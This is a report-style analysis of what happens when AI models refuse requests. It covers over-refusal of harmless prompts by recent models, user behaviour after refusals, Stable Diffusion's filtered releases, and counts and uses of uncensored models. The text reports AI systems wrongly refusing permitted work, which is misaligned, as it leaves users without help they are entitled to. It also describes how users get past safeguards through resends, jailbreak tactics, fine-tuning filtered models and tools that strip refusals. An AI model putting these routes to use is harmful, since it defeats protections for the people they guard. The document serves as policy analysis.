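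These rates come from older models. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026) tested more recent AI tools on designing interactive stories. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused four harmless prompts after a safety filter classified them as forbidden hacking content, and the classification stayed the same over several attempts. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Some refused requests went through on a second try, and others only after the researchers stated that the content was fictitious. The researchers chose these tasks to test design skill, so the results can't be used to estimate how often the models refuse ordinary users. They do show that leading models in 2026 still wrongly refuse some requests.

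Moving to a local model does not always prevent refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that small models run on organisations' own computers wrongly refuse some requests, and do so more often when the prompt sets a criminal-law context. A law office that brought its AI work in-house to protect confidential files could still meet refusals unless it chose an uncensored model.

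Other people stop using the model altogether. One Reddit user in Gao's study described being "afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings, and then just not using it". The restriction would look successful here if judged only by the fall in use, although it had prevented no harm.

### What people type next

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, matched near-identical prompts in 354,127 logged conversations with 15 models released up to 2025, and checked whether the user wrote again in the same conversation. Comparing everyone who met a refusal with everyone who got an answer would be misleading, because the two groups asked for different things. Matching is possible because a language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer the same prompt in another. One prompt appeared word for word in ten conversations with the same model, which refused nine times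 and complied once.

Users of a small model called Koala were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but only 3 points less likely once Kireyev compared similar prompts. People who make risky requests often stop early whatever the model does.

Kireyev could precisely estimate the effect of a refusal in 13 cases, each covering one model in one set of conversations. In seven, a refusal lowered the share of users who wrote again by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no clear effect. The effect also depended on the users, since refusals by the same version of GPT-4o lowered that share by 7.6 points in one set of conversations and 2.9 in another. For a January 2024 version of GPT-4, Kireyev's figures imply that about 21% of users wrote again after a refusal, compared with about 31% who would have done so after an answer.

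Across the 13 cases, 58% of the messages users sent after a refusal repeated or reworded the request, 20% escalated to jailbreak tactics such as role-play or threats, 10% changed the subject, and 8% complained. With GPT-3.5, many users sent an empty message, which made the model try again, and it often produced the content it had just refused.

If these shares hold for the January 2024 model, about 17 in 100 people kept pressing in the same conversation after a refusal, and nearly 80 wrote nothing more there. Some of those 80 may have tried again in a new conversation, which Kireyev's method cannot track. Deshmukh and colleagues found that when people reworked a story prompt, they did so in a new conversation 94% of the time. In the story requests, 17% of the prompts that came after a refusal repeated the previous prompt, compared with 8% otherwise. About 36% of these resends got an answer,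 so about 6% of the prompts after a refusal were successful resends, not counting reworded requests.

The share of users who get around a refusal may have fallen since then. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) tested how sixty models respond when a user pushes back, and found that newer models hold their position more often than older ones. Some users who would once have got past a refusal and stayed with the same model may therefore now go elsewhere.

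There is very little direct evidence of people moving to another model after a refusal. One person Tang and colleagues interviewed turned to Google's Gemini after refusals from ChatGPT, and said that it could not go as deep as they wanted but at least gave some guidance. Gemini is also a hosted model with its own restrictions. Kireyev also cites a 2020 study of a banking chatbot, in which about 45% of long-term departures followed a single failure to make progress. But the bank's customers were not asking for anything forbidden, and they could presumably still do their banking another way.

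Chat logs have one advantage over the experiments because some of the people in them really wanted what the model refused. But WildChat gave its users free access to OpenAI's models in return for publishing their conversations. Free access gave people a reason to stay after a refusal, and anyone planning a serious crime had good reason to ask somewhere else in the first place because their conversations would be published.

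## Stable Diffusion: adoption of filtered and unfiltered versions

Chat logs don't show whether someone switched to another company's model after a refusal. Switching is easier to track with image models because hobbyists publish their fine-tunes on websites that count them. Stable Diffusion is the most useful example. Its developer, Stability AI, included sexual images in the training data for the first version, removed them for the second, and did not describe its filtering for the third. People could download whichever version they preferred.

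### The releases and the arguments over them

Stable Diffusion generates images from written prompts. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, which another part of the model uses to turn random noise into an image step by step. Version 1.x came out between August and October 2022. Stability AI and its partners used OpenAI's CLIP as the encoder and trained the rest of the model on LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned images from the web. They did little to clean the collection, so the training data included pornography. The model came with a safety filter that users could switch off.

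Runway, which had helped develop Stable Diffusion, published the last of these versions, 1.5, in October. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take it down, but users in *Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face discussion of the takedown, then reported that Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, had withdrawn the request.

Version 2.0 followed in November 2022. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the company removed adult content with a detector made by LAION, the group behind the picture collection. The detector scores each picture from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe. Stability AI set the cut-off at 0.1, according to *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, Microsoft's catalogue page for the next version. This was strict, since *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) used a cut-off of 0.2 on a smaller LAION collection and called it conservative, and over 90% of the pictures there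 scored below 0.2.

Mostaque gave his reason on the chat service Discord, writing, "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem. Image models can combine concepts that appear only separately in their training data, so a model that can generate both children and sexual scenes may be able to generate abuse images even if it was trained on none. Child-safety organisations recommend keeping images of children out of any collection that contains adult sexual material. Stability AI kept the images of children and removed the sexual material.

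Some users called this censorship. A moderator of Unstable Diffusion, a community for sexual AI images, compared image models to a paintbrush, which has no restrictions on what it can paint. The group planned a Kickstarter campaign to fund unrestricted models. Mostaque replied that people could fine-tune the new version on NSFW pictures themselves and compared it to a pizza base that the community could top as it liked.

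Users also had complaints unrelated to nudity. They had been adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", a game artist, to their prompts to get polished fantasy scenes, and this no longer worked. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* attributed this to Stability AI deleting artists' names from the picture labels. Mostaque denied it and blamed the text encoder. Stability AI had replaced OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, which LAION had trained on its own data, and he said that OpenAI's data had been full of artists and celebrities while LAION's was not. Fortune (2022) thought it reasonable to assume that the company also wanted to avoid lawsuits, a subject Mostaque was reportedly less keen to discuss. Users had to relearn how to write prompts. Willison (2022) found that many old tricks had stopped working, but listing what the picture should leave out now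 worked very well.

The strict filter had also made harmless pictures of people worse. On December 7, Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good results. To fix this, the company released version 2.1 that day. It had trained version 2.0 for another 55,000 steps with the old cut-off of 0.1, then for 155,000 steps with a cut-off of 0.98, which removes only pictures that the detector is almost certain are adult content. Stability AI said that the new setting still removed adult content but excluded fewer harmless pictures by mistake, and that bodies and hands had improved.

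Stability AI released SDXL, a larger model, in July 2023. Its technical report on the model gave no details about NSFW images in the training data.

Versions 2.0 and 2.1 did not refuse requests for nudity, but they usually produced disappointing pictures because they had been trained on too few images of naked bodies to draw them well. Users had no refusal to get around by rewording the request or arguing, as they might with a chatbot. To get nudity, they had to train the model further, find someone else's fine-tune or, most easily, go back to version 1.x.

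The approach also confused some people who wanted restrictions. In *Stable Diffusion v2*, a discussion on the forum of the teaching group fast.ai, a user who ran a Twitter bot asked how to switch on the safety filter for version 2.0, because it seemed to be off by default. Another user had assumed that the model was already safe.

### How much explicit material each version produces

Filtering the training pictures reduced explicit output. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) compared versions 1.5, 2.1 and SDXL in three case studies, and 1.5 produced many unsafe images in all three. Version 2.1 produced less sexual material, even when the prompt contained explicit words, but still produced some. The study rated SDXL a significant improvement on both, especially for sexual images.

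The data filter did little to reduce other kinds of offensive images, which it was not meant to catch. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) tested version 2.0 on prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. The results were inappropriate 44% of the time for hate prompts, 40% for harassment and 44% for violence. The paper also proposed steering the model away from such content as it generates an image. Adding steering to the unfiltered version 1.4 worked better than the data filtering in 2.0, and combining the two worked best. At its strongest setting, steering cut the hate figure for version 2.0 from 44% to 15%. However, people who run the model on their own computers can turn steering off, as they could the safety filter that came with version 1.x, while data filtering is harder to undo.

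### What hobbyists built on each version

Civitai is the main website for sharing fine-tunes of image models, and it labels both the fine-tunes and the pictures people make with them. Kamachee and colleagues searched it for "nsfw", "nude" and "naked" under each version of Stable Diffusion and counted the fine-tunes tagged as NSFW. They also divided this count by the number of SFW fine-tunes and reported the ratio, so the number of SFW fine-tunes can be calculated. Their ratio for video models is different, because it divides a model's share of all NSFW material by its share of all SFW material.

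| | 1.x | 2.x | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW search hits | 179,345+ | 128 | 300,000+ |
| NSFW fine-tunes | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| NSFW fine-tunes for each SFW one | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| SFW fine-tunes (worked out) | about 75,700 | about 930 | about 27,600 |
| All fine-tunes (worked out) | about 112,700 | about 1,100 | about 46,600 |

The search counts are imprecise. Civitai shows at most 100,000 results per search, and one of the version 1.x searches exceeded that limit. The SDXL total is exactly three times the limit, so all three of its searches probably exceeded it too, and the totals can't be used to tell which of the two has more. The same picture may also be counted under more than one search word. None of this affects the main result, because 128 hits is very few by any comparison.

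Stable Diffusion 1.x has about 200 times as many NSFW fine-tunes as version 2.x, which Kamachee and colleagues present as a success for data filtering. But it also has about 80 times as many harmless ones. If 2.x had attracted the same mix of projects as 1.x, its 930 harmless fine-tunes would have come with about 460 NSFW ones instead of 186. The difference in mix therefore accounts for about 270 of the roughly 36,900 NSFW fine-tunes by which 2.x trails 1.x. The rest of the gap exists because hobbyists built very little of any kind on 2.x.

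The filter also did little to reduce the total amount of sexual material. Nearly all the NSFW fine-tunes in the table were made for the other two models, and only about 0.3% for version 2.x. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) uses records of more than 40 million images posted on Civitai between November 2022 and December 2024. Users posted about 1,500 NSFW images in December 2022, the month of version 2.1, and about 127,000 in June 2023, the last full month before SDXL. The NSFW share of all images rose from 26% to 51% between those two months, and by December 2024 it was 80%.

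Civitai was a new site in late 2022, and most of this growth would probably have happened whatever Stability AI did. Its NSFW label also covers everything above the mildest of five levels, and classifiers of this kind wrongly flag images of women more often than images of men. Even so, the numbers show that the filter in version 2.x did not hold back sexual images on the site, since the people making them did not need to use that version.

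Nor do these counts show that users moved. They mostly stayed where they were and ignored the new release.

### Did the filter sink version 2?

One explanation of the collapse is that the filter drove everyone away, including people who had no interest in making nudes. Some users blamed the filter. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit post that calls version 2.0 "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW content". People who make sexual pictures may also build a large share of the tools that others use. Wagner and Cetinic listed the 30 most-downloaded add-ons on Civitai in January 2025. The most popular, with 594,253 downloads, is a general aid to picture quality, and several others repair hands or sharpen detail. These add-ons work only with the base model they were made for. If the most active hobbyists stay with version 1.x, people who make landscapes have a good reason to stay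 too.

The filter could also have put off harmless users directly, because it removed so many ordinary pictures of people. Microsoft's catalogue page still warns that version 2.1 may not draw faces and people properly. This problem would come from inaccurate filtering rather than from leaving out nudity, so a more accurate detector might avoid it. One reader of The Algorithmic Bridge argued that open models face a harder choice than hosted ones. A hosted image generator like Midjourney can train on nudity so that the model learns how bodies look, then block prompts for it, while a company that gives its model away has to filter the training pictures and accept worse results.

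The other explanation is that version 2.x failed for reasons unconnected with nudity. It came out only three months after version 1.x and used a different encoder, so the prompts people had just learned and the add-ons they had just made no longer suited it. It had also lost artist styles and celebrities, and another post quoted by Kamachee and colleagues described 2.0 as "pretty poor for celebrities, artists, and NSFW content". The Algorithmic Bridge judged Midjourney's model of the time much better in quality, so some people who cared mainly about the art had an alternative.

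Version 2.1 is a partial test of whether the filter alone drove users away, because it relaxed the filter and kept the new encoder. The looser filter didn't bring them back. About six months later, *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023), which called the new threshold "much more lenient", tested some popular community fine-tunes. One was based on version 1.5 and aimed at realistic photographs, and another blended several 1.x models to get better-looking pictures. Neither purpose obviously required nudity. But the test is inconclusive, because 2.1 was still much weaker than 1.5 at explicit images and many users had already made up their minds by the time it came out.

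Version 2.1 did better against SDXL on Hugging Face than on Civitai. Stability AI's Hugging Face page for version 2.1, *stable-diffusion-2-1*, had about 4,030 likes, and its page for SDXL, *stable-diffusion-xl-base-1.0*, had about 6,190. SDXL therefore had about 50% more likes, while on Civitai it has more than 40 times as many fine-tunes. Likes are a crude measure, since they never expire and these counts come from different dates. Even so, researchers and software developers, who use Hugging Face more than Civitai's hobbyists do, seem to have minded version 2.x much less. This fits with the filter mattering most where sexual content was already a large part of what people did.

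Stability AI changed the filter and the encoder at the same time, so counts of fine-tunes cannot separate their effects. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model's design and the community's preferences may have contributed. The 80-fold fall in harmless fine-tunes suggests that these changes mattered a great deal. A cleaner test would be to release, on the same day, two versions of one model that differ only in the filter, but no developer has done this.

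### Teaching a filtered model what it missed

Mostaque had told his critics to put the nudity back themselves. Creţu and colleagues tested how easy it is to restore what a developer has filtered out. Stability AI had filtered out nudity, whereas the researchers studied removing children and keeping everything else, partly because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit". They could not lawfully or ethically test for abuse images, so they tested for pictures of a child wearing glasses instead, and asked human raters whether each picture showed one.

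The first difficulty was finding the pictures to remove. Of more than 20 automatic methods compared, the best caught 94% of the pictures of children, so in a collection of billions it would miss millions. In one of the two test sets, it also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children. The same kind of mistake had removed many pictures of ordinary people from the training data for version 2.0.

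They then trained image models from scratch on two collections, one of 2.3 million pictures and one of 34 million, with and without the filter. To measure difficulty they estimated how many pictures someone would have to generate to have a 95% chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

and the measure is the smallest n that brings this to 0.95. For the filtered models it was never more than 12, which means that more than one attempt in five succeeded. The filter did change the pictures, since the children in them looked at least six years older. But further training on 1,000 ordinary pictures of children removed nearly all of the extra difficulty. One of the filtered models then needed one more attempt than its unfiltered twin, and the other needed no more.

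A better detector would not have solved this. To imitate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Sprigatito, a Pokémon character introduced in November 2022, too recently for the model to have seen it. No prompt they tried produced it. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures from a web search, 87 of 100 images showed Sprigatito wearing glasses, as prompted. They conclude that filtering gives limited protection to models whose weights stay private and none to open-weight models. Koltermann (2026), in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, quotes Creţu as saying that filtering makes CSAM harder to generate "but not hard enough to stop a determined user".

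Filtering also changed pictures unrelated to its target. For the prompt "mother", the filtered models produced noticeably older women, and the pictures no longer included babies. One of the models became worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most of the playgrounds in its training pictures had children in them.

These experiments used small models, and a character or a pair of glasses may be easier to teach than convincing nudity. They still help explain the 186 NSFW fine-tunes on version 2.x. Such fine-tuning usually takes less than an hour on a small graphics processor, and Microsoft offers a ready-made tool for fine-tuning 2.1. Hobbyists who wanted nudity in version 2.x could almost certainly have added it, but they had little reason to because they could run version 1.x on the same computer.

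If there had been no unfiltered version, more users would probably have fine-tuned the filtered one. This takes less effort than it seems in a community that shares models, because only one person has to do the fine-tuning and everyone else can download the result. Kamachee and colleagues still regard the extra step as a real barrier, and it may be one when nobody shares the fine-tunes or a website removes them. They also cite newer methods that alter a trained model so that it resists relearning. One of these resisted up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on NSFW pictures. Creţu and colleagues ran 5,000 steps in 16 minutes in their main experiment, so that resistance might delay an attacker by only a few minutes, although steps in different experiments are not strictly comparable.

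A few hundred pictures may be enough to restore a missing subject, whereas biology filters on language models held up far longer.

### SDXL, Pony Diffusion, Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux

SDXL has the highest ratio of NSFW to harmless fine-tunes in the table. Kamachee and colleagues infer from this that Stability AI, after the backlash, "appears to have reverted to again training models on NSFW content". But the company never said so, and *Image-Perfect Imperfections* found SDXL less explicit than its predecessors when people used it as released. Nobody outside the company knows how much it filtered, so it would be circular to infer the filtering from the ratio and then cite the ratio as evidence that filtering reduces sexual use.

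Both findings can be true, because hobbyists can modify a model after its release to produce more explicit images, and SDXL was good enough at everything else to be worth the effort. If this is right, the original model's modest reduction in explicit output made little difference to how people ended up using it.

Pony Diffusion, a fine-tune of SDXL by the small developer PurpleSmart.AI, specialises in cartoon-like characters. By January 2025 hobbyists were fine-tuning Pony itself. Of the 30 most-downloaded add-ons on Wagner and Cetinic's list, at least 18 were for version 1.5, three for Pony and two for SDXL, and none was listed for version 2.x. One of the Pony add-ons, a collection of drawing styles, came second overall with 520,245 downloads. Civitai treats Pony as a separate base model, so the figures for SDXL may leave out much of what people built on it.

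Stability AI's next release, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, was also poorly received. After it came out in June 2024, users soon filled forums with its mangled pictures of people lying on grass, and many blamed another nudity filter. The licence put people off too, and Civitai temporarily stopped hosting models based on Stable Diffusion 3 while its staff worked out what the terms meant. Stability AI conceded that the model had fallen short, loosened the licence and released version 3.5 in October 2024. As with 2.0, a suspected filter, poor anatomy and an unrelated annoyance coincided, so the episode adds little to the case for either explanation.

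*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reported that Stability AI's two most popular models on Hugging Face in early 2025 were still version 1.5 and SDXL, with 5 million downloads a month between them. Version 1.5 had over 3 million of these, more than two years after its release. Both were downloaded more than the 2.x and 3.x models, which suggests that most people were using them, although monthly downloads are not a count of people because automated programs download the same files repeatedly.

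Flux is the strongest evidence that a restricted model can still win users. Black Forest Labs, founded by several of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion, released it in August 2024. The most popular version, Flux.1-dev, has a licence that limits commercial use, and the company prohibits uses including non-consensual nudity. Within months it had 1.1 million downloads a month on Hugging Face. Hawkins and colleagues also counted fine-tunes on Civitai with either model family's name in their titles, leaving out rarely used ones, and found 3,072 for Flux and 7,119 for all versions of Stable Diffusion. Flux was less than a year old and already had 30% of the two families' combined total.

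Flux drew text and hands far better than the older models, and people were evidently willing to learn a new system for this, as they had not been for version 2.0. A restriction therefore doesn't prevent adoption if the model is otherwise good enough. But Flux is not a clean test of data filtering, because its developer has not disclosed what data it was trained on, which *Haste Makes Waste?* notes is usual for image models. Despite the company's rules, hobbyists made sexual add-ons for Flux, as they had for SDXL. Hawkins and colleagues found that Flux's arrival sped up the creation of models that imitate real people.

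Version 1.5 has kept its users partly because websites have continued to offer it. In the year after researchers found child abuse images in its training data, IEEE Spectrum published an article whose writers had asked Hugging Face and Civitai why they still hosted the model. Removing it would at least have made the unfiltered version harder to find for newcomers, the users a filtered release is most likely to keep.

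## Uncensored language models: supply, downloads and uses

Hugging Face hosts uncensored language models publicly, so anyone can count them. Totals published by academics, a security company and a hobbyist range from about 3,500 models to more than 11,000, mostly because each counted something different.

### How many uncensored models there are

For *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the AI security company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that suggest a model is uncensored, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything 15 prolific uploaders had published. It collected 17,727 candidates from January 2024 to early March 2026 and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to classify them. GPT-5 rejected 30% as irrelevant. It classified 3,471 as originals, meaning the uploader had deliberately weakened the model's safeguards, and 8,164 as compressed copies that run more easily on ordinary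 computers, an average of 2.4 copies per original. Nobody checked GPT-5's decisions against human judgement, so the error rate is unknown.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched Hugging Face for similar terms up to September 9, 2025, and found 8,608 pages, most with a single model. The count includes both originals and copies. The search terms also included "roleplay", and a model made for role-play may refuse as often as the model it was built from.

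Sokhansanj also sent 50 unsafe requests, on subjects such as fraud and election disinformation, to 20 altered models and five ordinary ones. The altered models complied with 80.0% on average and the ordinary ones with 19.2%, though one ordinary model, a small version of DeepSeek's R1, complied with 39%. On requests for harmful instructions, the ordinary models complied with almost none and the altered ones with more than three quarters. The "uncensored" label is therefore mostly accurate. GPT-5 scored the answers, and it agreed with Sokhansanj's own judgement on almost all of a sample of 300. Partial answers counted as compliance, and Sokhansanj did not check the quality of the answers.

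Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) report the highest total, 11,598 uncensored models, in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. They started from known uncensored models and training collections, then used a program to infer which related models were also uncensored. They tested a random sample of 84, and all met their definition of uncensored. But that definition covers any model without proper safeguards, including models that were never trained to refuse. The most popular model they found, with over 19 million downloads, is a base model from the French company Mistral. Developers use base models to build other products, so those downloads are weak evidence of demand for uncensored chat.

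Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, whose program automates the removal of refusals, told the Financial Times in May 2026 that people had made more than 3,500 models with it since its release in 2025, and that those models had 13 million downloads. The Irish Times carried the story as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. His total is close to 10a Labs' only by coincidence, since 10a Labs counted models made by any method and stopped counting in early March.

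| Source | What it counted | Models | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | Originals, January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 | not reported |
| Sokhansanj | Originals, copies and role-play models, up to September 2025 | 8,608 | 43.1 million |
| Lin and colleagues | Any model without safeguards, altered or not | 11,598 | over 19 million for the most popular |
| Weidmann, in The Irish Times | Models made with his program, up to May 2026 | over 3,500 | 13 million |

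10a Labs and Alice both work in AI security, so they gain business when AI developers worry about misuse. Alice worked with Financial Times reporters to run the newspaper's tests and gave NPR its example from a cybercrime forum. Weidmann also has a reason to quote large numbers, since they show that his program is popular. These interests don't make the figures wrong, and 10a Labs' count of models is lower than either academic count. But Sokhansanj published the code and data behind the 8,608 figure, so others can check it, while the only source for the 13 million is Weidmann himself.

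### Supply grew faster than use

According to 10a Labs, hobbyists uploaded about 89 new originals a month before Weidmann's program appeared and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. WXXI News reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by the method that is now most popular, compared with about 600 in 2024.

10a Labs also counted applications, which it defined as projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. Developers added about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. This growth began in mid-2025, months before the surge in new models. 10a Labs links it to software that downloads and runs a model on a home computer with a single command. If that is right, the difficulty of running a model was holding people back more than any shortage of models.

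The copies make the supply of uncensored models hard to reduce. Three accounts produced 52% of the copies, and one of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs reports that further copies of these models still circulate, but did not measure whether fewer people used them after the account disappeared. In Sokhansanj's data, the 20 most-downloaded accounts received 86% of downloads, so a site that wanted to make the models harder to get could start with those accounts. Weidmann told NPR that he is working to keep his program available if sites like Hugging Face remove the models.

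### What the downloads can show

The 43.1 million downloads of uncensored models that Sokhansanj counted are only slightly more than the 38.4 million that one ordinary model, Alibaba's free Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had at the time. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked downloads of about 1,500 leading open-weight models. In September 2025 the two largest families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, had about 325 million each, so the uncensored models had about 7% as many downloads as these two families together. This percentage is too high, because Sokhansanj included repackaged copies while Lambert and Brand tracked the main releases.

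By March 2026 Lambert and Brand had counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models and 723 million of American ones, about 1.9 billion in all. Weidmann's figure of 13 million would be 0.7% of that. His program had been available for only about half a year, but people downloaded Qwen models 153.6 million times in February 2026 alone.

As with image models, the number of downloads is not the number of people, because some requests are automated. Enthusiasts also often try several versions. Lambert and Brand think repeated and automated requests inflate the totals most for small models, which are the ones hobbyists mostly uncensor.

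The count of 43.1 million downloads could also understate the number of users. A company that downloads a model once to its own servers may serve thousands of customers with it. People also get models from sites that Hugging Face doesn't track. In 10a Labs' data, 43% of the applications refer users to Ollama, a separate service for home computers, and only 14% to direct downloads from Hugging Face.

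More than a billion people use hosted chatbots. If every one of the 43.1 million downloads were a different person, they would equal about 4% of that. This small share doesn't show that refusals work, because most chatbot users rarely ask for anything a model would refuse. It would be better to compare downloads with the number of people who want something that hosted models won't give them, but nobody knows that number. If 2% of a billion users regularly hit a refusal they care about, that is 20 million people, and if five million of them used uncensored models, a quarter of the group would have moved. The download figures are as consistent with that as with almost nobody having moved.

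The supply of uncensored models doesn't measure displacement either. People who download one may, like the members of r/LocalLLaMA, want privacy or a lower bill, and they may still use ChatGPT every day for everything else. A large supply makes a high value of d possible in the displacement formula but doesn't show what d is. To measure d, researchers would have to follow the same people from one tool to the other, or check whether downloads jumped when a company tightened the rules on a hosted model. The jumps Sokhansanj found seem instead to follow releases of new open-weight models, which give hobbyists new material to alter.

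### What people use them for

Of the 1,643 applications that 10a Labs identified, 37% are general chatbots, 16% are cybersecurity tools and 16% process documents. Only 92 (6%) are for sexual role-play or stories. GPT-5 classified 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as fraud, hacking or writing malware. It classified the rest as ambiguous and none as harmless. Some of the document tools very probably are harmless, so the 25% is more informative than the 75% classified as ambiguous.

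Most of these projects are small. GitHub users can star projects they like, and all 1,643 together had about 11,600 stars, an average of about seven each. Commercial services are probably more important. Lin and colleagues searched seven online directories of AI tools and found 52 web applications running on uncensored models, including Muah.AI, which reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. 10a Labs describes Venice.ai, a company that sells access to uncensored models alongside mainstream ones such as Claude and Gemini. Customers of these services don't have to install anything, so they avoid most of the difficulty that keeps people from running a model at home.

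The best data on what people do with open-weight models comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of models. In *State of AI* (2025), Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, who work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter's traffic. Role-play made up about 52% of the open-weight models' tokens. Between May and late 2025, proprietary models' share of role-play fell from about 70% to 42%, while that of open-weight models made outside China rose from 22% to 43%. Aubakirova and colleagues think one attraction of open models is that content filters constrain them less.

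In late 2025, proprietary models still handled about two thirds of all OpenRouter traffic and most of the work outside role-play, including programming. Role-play users were therefore much more likely than others to choose an open-weight model, as would be expected if restrictions were driving them away from proprietary ones.

But proprietary models' share could have fallen from 70% to 42% without any users leaving. If total role-play grew by more than two thirds in those months (70 ÷ 42 is about 1.67), the amount on proprietary models increased. Much of the growth could have come from new users who went straight to open-weight models. Price is another possible cause, since long conversations use many tokens and open-weight models are often cheaper.

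OpenRouter's customers also change models quickly for reasons that have little to do with refusals. Meta's models accounted for 37.4% of the open-model tokens there in January 2025 and none by August, according to Lambert and Brand, as a series of Chinese models took over. Customers can switch by choosing another name from a list, so switching is much easier for them than for most chatbot users.

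The role-play category is also broad. Aubakirova and colleagues counted ordinary role-playing games together with anything labelled "adult", and a Google program sorted the traffic using only the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. The sample was about 0.25% of requests, all from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. People writing things they wanted to keep private may have declined, so the sample may understate explicit use.

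Very little of this traffic can have gone to uncensored models, because only one of the 529 models on OpenRouter was uncensored when Sokhansanj checked in October 2025. Most people who left proprietary models for role-play therefore went to ordinary open-weight models, which their developers had trained to refuse some things, and still used a hosted service. If restrictions pushed them out, many seem to have been content with looser ones.

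### A political restriction: DeepSeek R1

Chinese models refuse some questions because Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that harms the nation's image. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025 under these rules, and its app would not discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. The app still went to the top of the app-store charts, as Meyer (2025) reported within days in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*.

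ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* gives several reasons why users didn't mind the censorship in Chinese models. Most never ask about Chinese politics, and businesses want a model to answer questions like "Where is my order?" The censorship is also easy to overlook. When researchers at the University of Southern California asked DeepSeek's R1 more than 600 politically sensitive questions, it left fewer than 2% unanswered. More often, it answered with propaganda or evaded the question.

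Users who objected to the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 could soon get a free version without it. Within weeks, the American AI company Perplexity released R1 1776, which it had retrained to answer questions on the censored subjects. *R1dacted* (2025) puts the number of subjects at about 300. In Perplexity's tests of a smaller version, *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*, the score for Chinese censorship fell from 80.53 to 0.2, while scores in mathematics and general knowledge barely changed.

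Perplexity's *R1 1776* had far fewer downloads than DeepSeek's original R1. A copy of its page from around spring 2025 lists 57,030 downloads in the previous month, and by about autumn Perplexity's profile listed 12,100. The original R1 had reached 24.8 million downloads in total by May 2026, according to Lambert and Brand. If R1 1776 had repeated its spring figure every month for 15 months, it would have had about 860,000 downloads, roughly 3.5% of the original's. Its launch month may have been better, but the later figure suggests that most months were worse.

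The gap doesn't measure how many people the censorship bothered. The full R1 is far too large for a home computer, so most people use it through a hosting company and aren't counted in downloads. They also had easier ways to avoid the censorship. ChinaFile reports that much of it applied to DeepSeek's own app and website, so people could avoid some of it by running the ordinary R1 elsewhere, and American cloud companies soon offered it. People could also ask ChatGPT about Tiananmen.

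The case is good evidence that people will accept a restriction on something they seldom want if the model is cheap and capable. That evidence doesn't extend to users who want the restricted thing every day. People who write erotic role-play notice the refusals at once, and no other feature of the model makes up for them.

### Criminals and extremists

Evidence on people who mean harm comes from a few scattered sources. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums and found 32 listings related to uncensored models. According to the listings, people mainly used the models for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. That is a small number of listings, but criminals also trade in private channels that the researchers could not search. Lin and colleagues also define "cybercriminal" activity broadly, including sexual role-play and storytelling, most of which is legal between adults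 in many countries.

Some of the movement on these forums had nothing to do with refusals by mainstream chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude. Experienced members showed newcomers how to build their own versions of commercial criminal chatbots, which charge for access. A fraudster who follows this advice replaces a paid unrestricted tool with a cheaper one, which may increase the total amount of misuse.

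Other offenders stay with mainstream chatbots. NPR reports that people have used them to plan mass violence and to make deepfake child sexual abuse material, despite the guardrails. Sometimes a cleverly worded prompt, even a request written as a poem, is enough to get past the guardrails. An earlier study that Lin and colleagues build on identified only eight models behind 212 malicious services. The sellers' tactics included using uncensored models and jailbreaking mainstream hosted ones.

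OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports on criminals and state-backed groups whose accounts they have closed. These reports can show that some offenders stay on the companies' models, but the companies can't track those who leave. Researchers who study underground forums mostly find people who went looking for unrestricted tools. Neither kind of source can provide the ratio of offenders who stay to those who leave, which is needed to judge whether refusals work.

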